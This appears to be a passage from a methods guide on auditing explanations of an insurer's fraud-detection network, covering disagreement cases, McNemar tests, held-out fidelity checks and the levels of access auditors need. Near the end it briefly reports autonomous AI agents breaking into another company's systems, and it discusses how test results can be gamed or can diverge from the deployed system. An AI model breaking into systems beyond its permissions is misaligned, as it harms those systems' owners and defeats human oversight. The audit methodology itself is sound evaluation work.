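The second control uses the fraud records instead of the network's verdicts, both to write the rules and to choose one. This selects the *new-policy rule*, "investigate claims over £2,000 on policies less than 60 days old", whereas the real run selected the *app rule*, "investigate claims over £2,000 filed through the insurer's app". Most new customers use the app and most long-standing customers telephone, so the two rules give the same answer on 94% of claims. The new-policy rule describes fraud, and the auditor has to find out whether it describes the network as well as the app rule does.

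The auditor should also score a rule that needs no explanation, such as "always pay". In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, language models scored 0.838 for 500 features of GPT-2 small on stored fuzzing tests, which ask about marked tokens. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, although the marks had to be reconstructed from the program's code. The study recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score.

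### Cases on which two rules disagree

The auditor runs both rules on the past claims, which requires no queries to the network. The rules give different verdicts on about 700 claims, and the auditor picks 20 of these at random and sends them to the network. Because only two verdicts are possible, the network's verdict on each claim must match one rule or the other. It matches the app rule in 18 cases.

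If the network were equally likely to side with either rule, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the app rule would be

(190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 211 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002

where 190, 20 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 18, 19 and 20 cases out of 20.

This is called the exact McNemar test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses a two-sided version to compare two models' answers. It drops every item that both models get right or both get wrong, because those items don't show which model is better. The auditor does the same, but counts a rule as right when it matches the network. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites earlier work that preferred McNemar's test to comparing two overall percentages.

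A random sample would need about 330 claims to include 20 on which the rules disagree, and about 2,000 if they disagreed on only 1% of claims. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) saves effort in the same way when comparing neural networks as models of human vision, by showing people images that the networks classify differently. The networks disagreed little or not at all on fifty ordinary handwritten digits, so people's answers to those would have given little evidence about which network was the better model.

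The calculation assumes that the 20 cases are independent. If they were ten pairs of near-identical claims, and the network always treated both members of a pair alike, the auditor would really have only ten cases. Liu and Yang adjust for repeated runs with the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of results, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation within groups. Here it gives 20 ÷ 2 = 10. Siding with the app rule in nine of ten cases has a chance of about 0.011, some fifty times higher than before.

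Even a decisive result shows only which of the two rules matches the network better. If the network's verdict differed from both rules on a third of the claims where they agree, the app rule would still match the network on 18 of the 20 claims where they disagree, but its fidelity would be about 68%. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) treats accuracy on cases where models disagree as a way to compare the models, not as an absolute measure of quality. If there were three or more possible verdicts, the network's verdict could also match neither rule, and the auditor should report how often that happens.

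### A failed rule and its replacement

The app rule scored 97% on the claims used to choose it. On the 400 claims set aside to judge it, the rule matched 372 verdicts. That is 93% (95% confidence interval 90% to 95%), which is below the pass mark.

The auditor reads the 28 mismatches and finds that 18 are small claims from one chain of garages, which the network marks for investigation whatever the amount. Adding "or the claim comes from this chain" to the explanation raises its score on the same claims to 97.5%, but this is no longer a test, because the auditor used those claims to write the addition. Hofman and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers adjust a model after a disappointing test score. The auditor therefore sends the network 400 more claims to test the revised explanation.

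| Check | Pass mark | App rule, first 400 claims | Revised rule, next 400 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Network's errors reproduced | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| Lead over new-policy rule | 3 points | 5 points | 9.5 points |
| Verdicts predicted on edited claims | 90 of 100 | not run | 94 of 100 |

For the last row, the auditor took 50 large claims made by telephone and changed only the method of filing. The network switched from "pay" to "investigate" in 46 cases, as the revised rule predicts. In another 50 claims, the auditor changed only the age of the policy, and the verdict stayed the same in 48.

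The auditor can now report that the network flags large claims filed through the app and all claims from the garage chain for investigation, and that the policy's age alone hardly ever matters. These findings hold for claims like the past ones and for copies edited in these two ways. The report should also include the number of candidate rules, the pass marks and the failure of the first rule, since a reader who saw only the last column would think the first attempt had succeeded.

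Liu and Yang's report is a good precedent. It lists seven changes they made to their plan before the first run and two calculations done only after they saw the main results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* likewise reports a registered test that went against the more alarming reading of its findings. The study found shortcuts in the test data, but the registered test, which used a single scorer, did not show that these shortcuts had changed how the features ranked.

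### What each pattern of results permits

Audits often end with some checks passed and others failed or never run. The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern supports.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| High score only on the inputs used to choose the rule | The rule was the best of its pool on those inputs |
| High fidelity on new inputs, but few of the model's errors reproduced | The rule describes the task and the model's correct answers |
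| High fidelity, but a rule written from the labels does equally well | Nothing in the score is specific to this model |
| Same explanation when the model is withheld or scrambled | The explainer did not need the model, though the explanation may be true |
| Clear win on disagreement cases, but low fidelity on new inputs | The rule is the better of two poor descriptions |
| High fidelity on new inputs, but wrong on edited ones | The rule predicts ordinary cases and may name the wrong input |
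| Passes on new inputs, errors, controls and edited inputs | The rule describes the model's behaviour on the kinds of input tested |
| All of these, and changes to internal parts have the predicted effects | There is also evidence for the internal steps named |
| No problem reported, by an explainer that misses planted flaws | The model may still have such flaws |

Agreement with published findings isn't in the table because an explainer may have read them, as Haklay and colleagues showed.

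### Checks that need only queries

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which allows queries, from grey-box access to some internal information and white-box access to all of it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, code and documents. Each kind of access makes further checks possible:

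| Access | Checks it adds |
|---|---|
| Past outputs only | Fidelity, controls with shuffled outputs and, if there are labels, agreement on errors |
| Queries | New and edited inputs, chosen disagreement cases, flaws added to the model's output |
| Some internal values | Whether a neuron is active on the inputs that its label predicts |
| Weights and full control | Scrambled or reordered weights, changes to internal values, flaws trained into a copy |
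| Training data and documents | A second model trained on the same data, the source of a shortcut |

The insurer's auditor used only the first two rows. The weights may add little to a description of behaviour. When Liu and Yang let Astra query two stroke networks and also see their weights, its surrogates had an average R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 for queries alone.

A complete check depends on honest answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues are less confident, because a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault. The guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system that handles real claims.

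Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when more queries can make up for less access. In one task, an auditing network estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. In another task, the auditing network had to detect when the developer reported the classifier's response to a different input. Access to internal values was decisive in this task, and the early layers helped most. Both tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to larger models.

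Outside investigators sometimes can't even query the model they are studying. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

As a partial safeguard, the insurer's auditor can submit some of the disagreement cases as ordinary claims, through customers who have agreed to help, and compare the verdicts with those from the test interface. If they differ, the rule may describe only the system that the insurer provided for testing.
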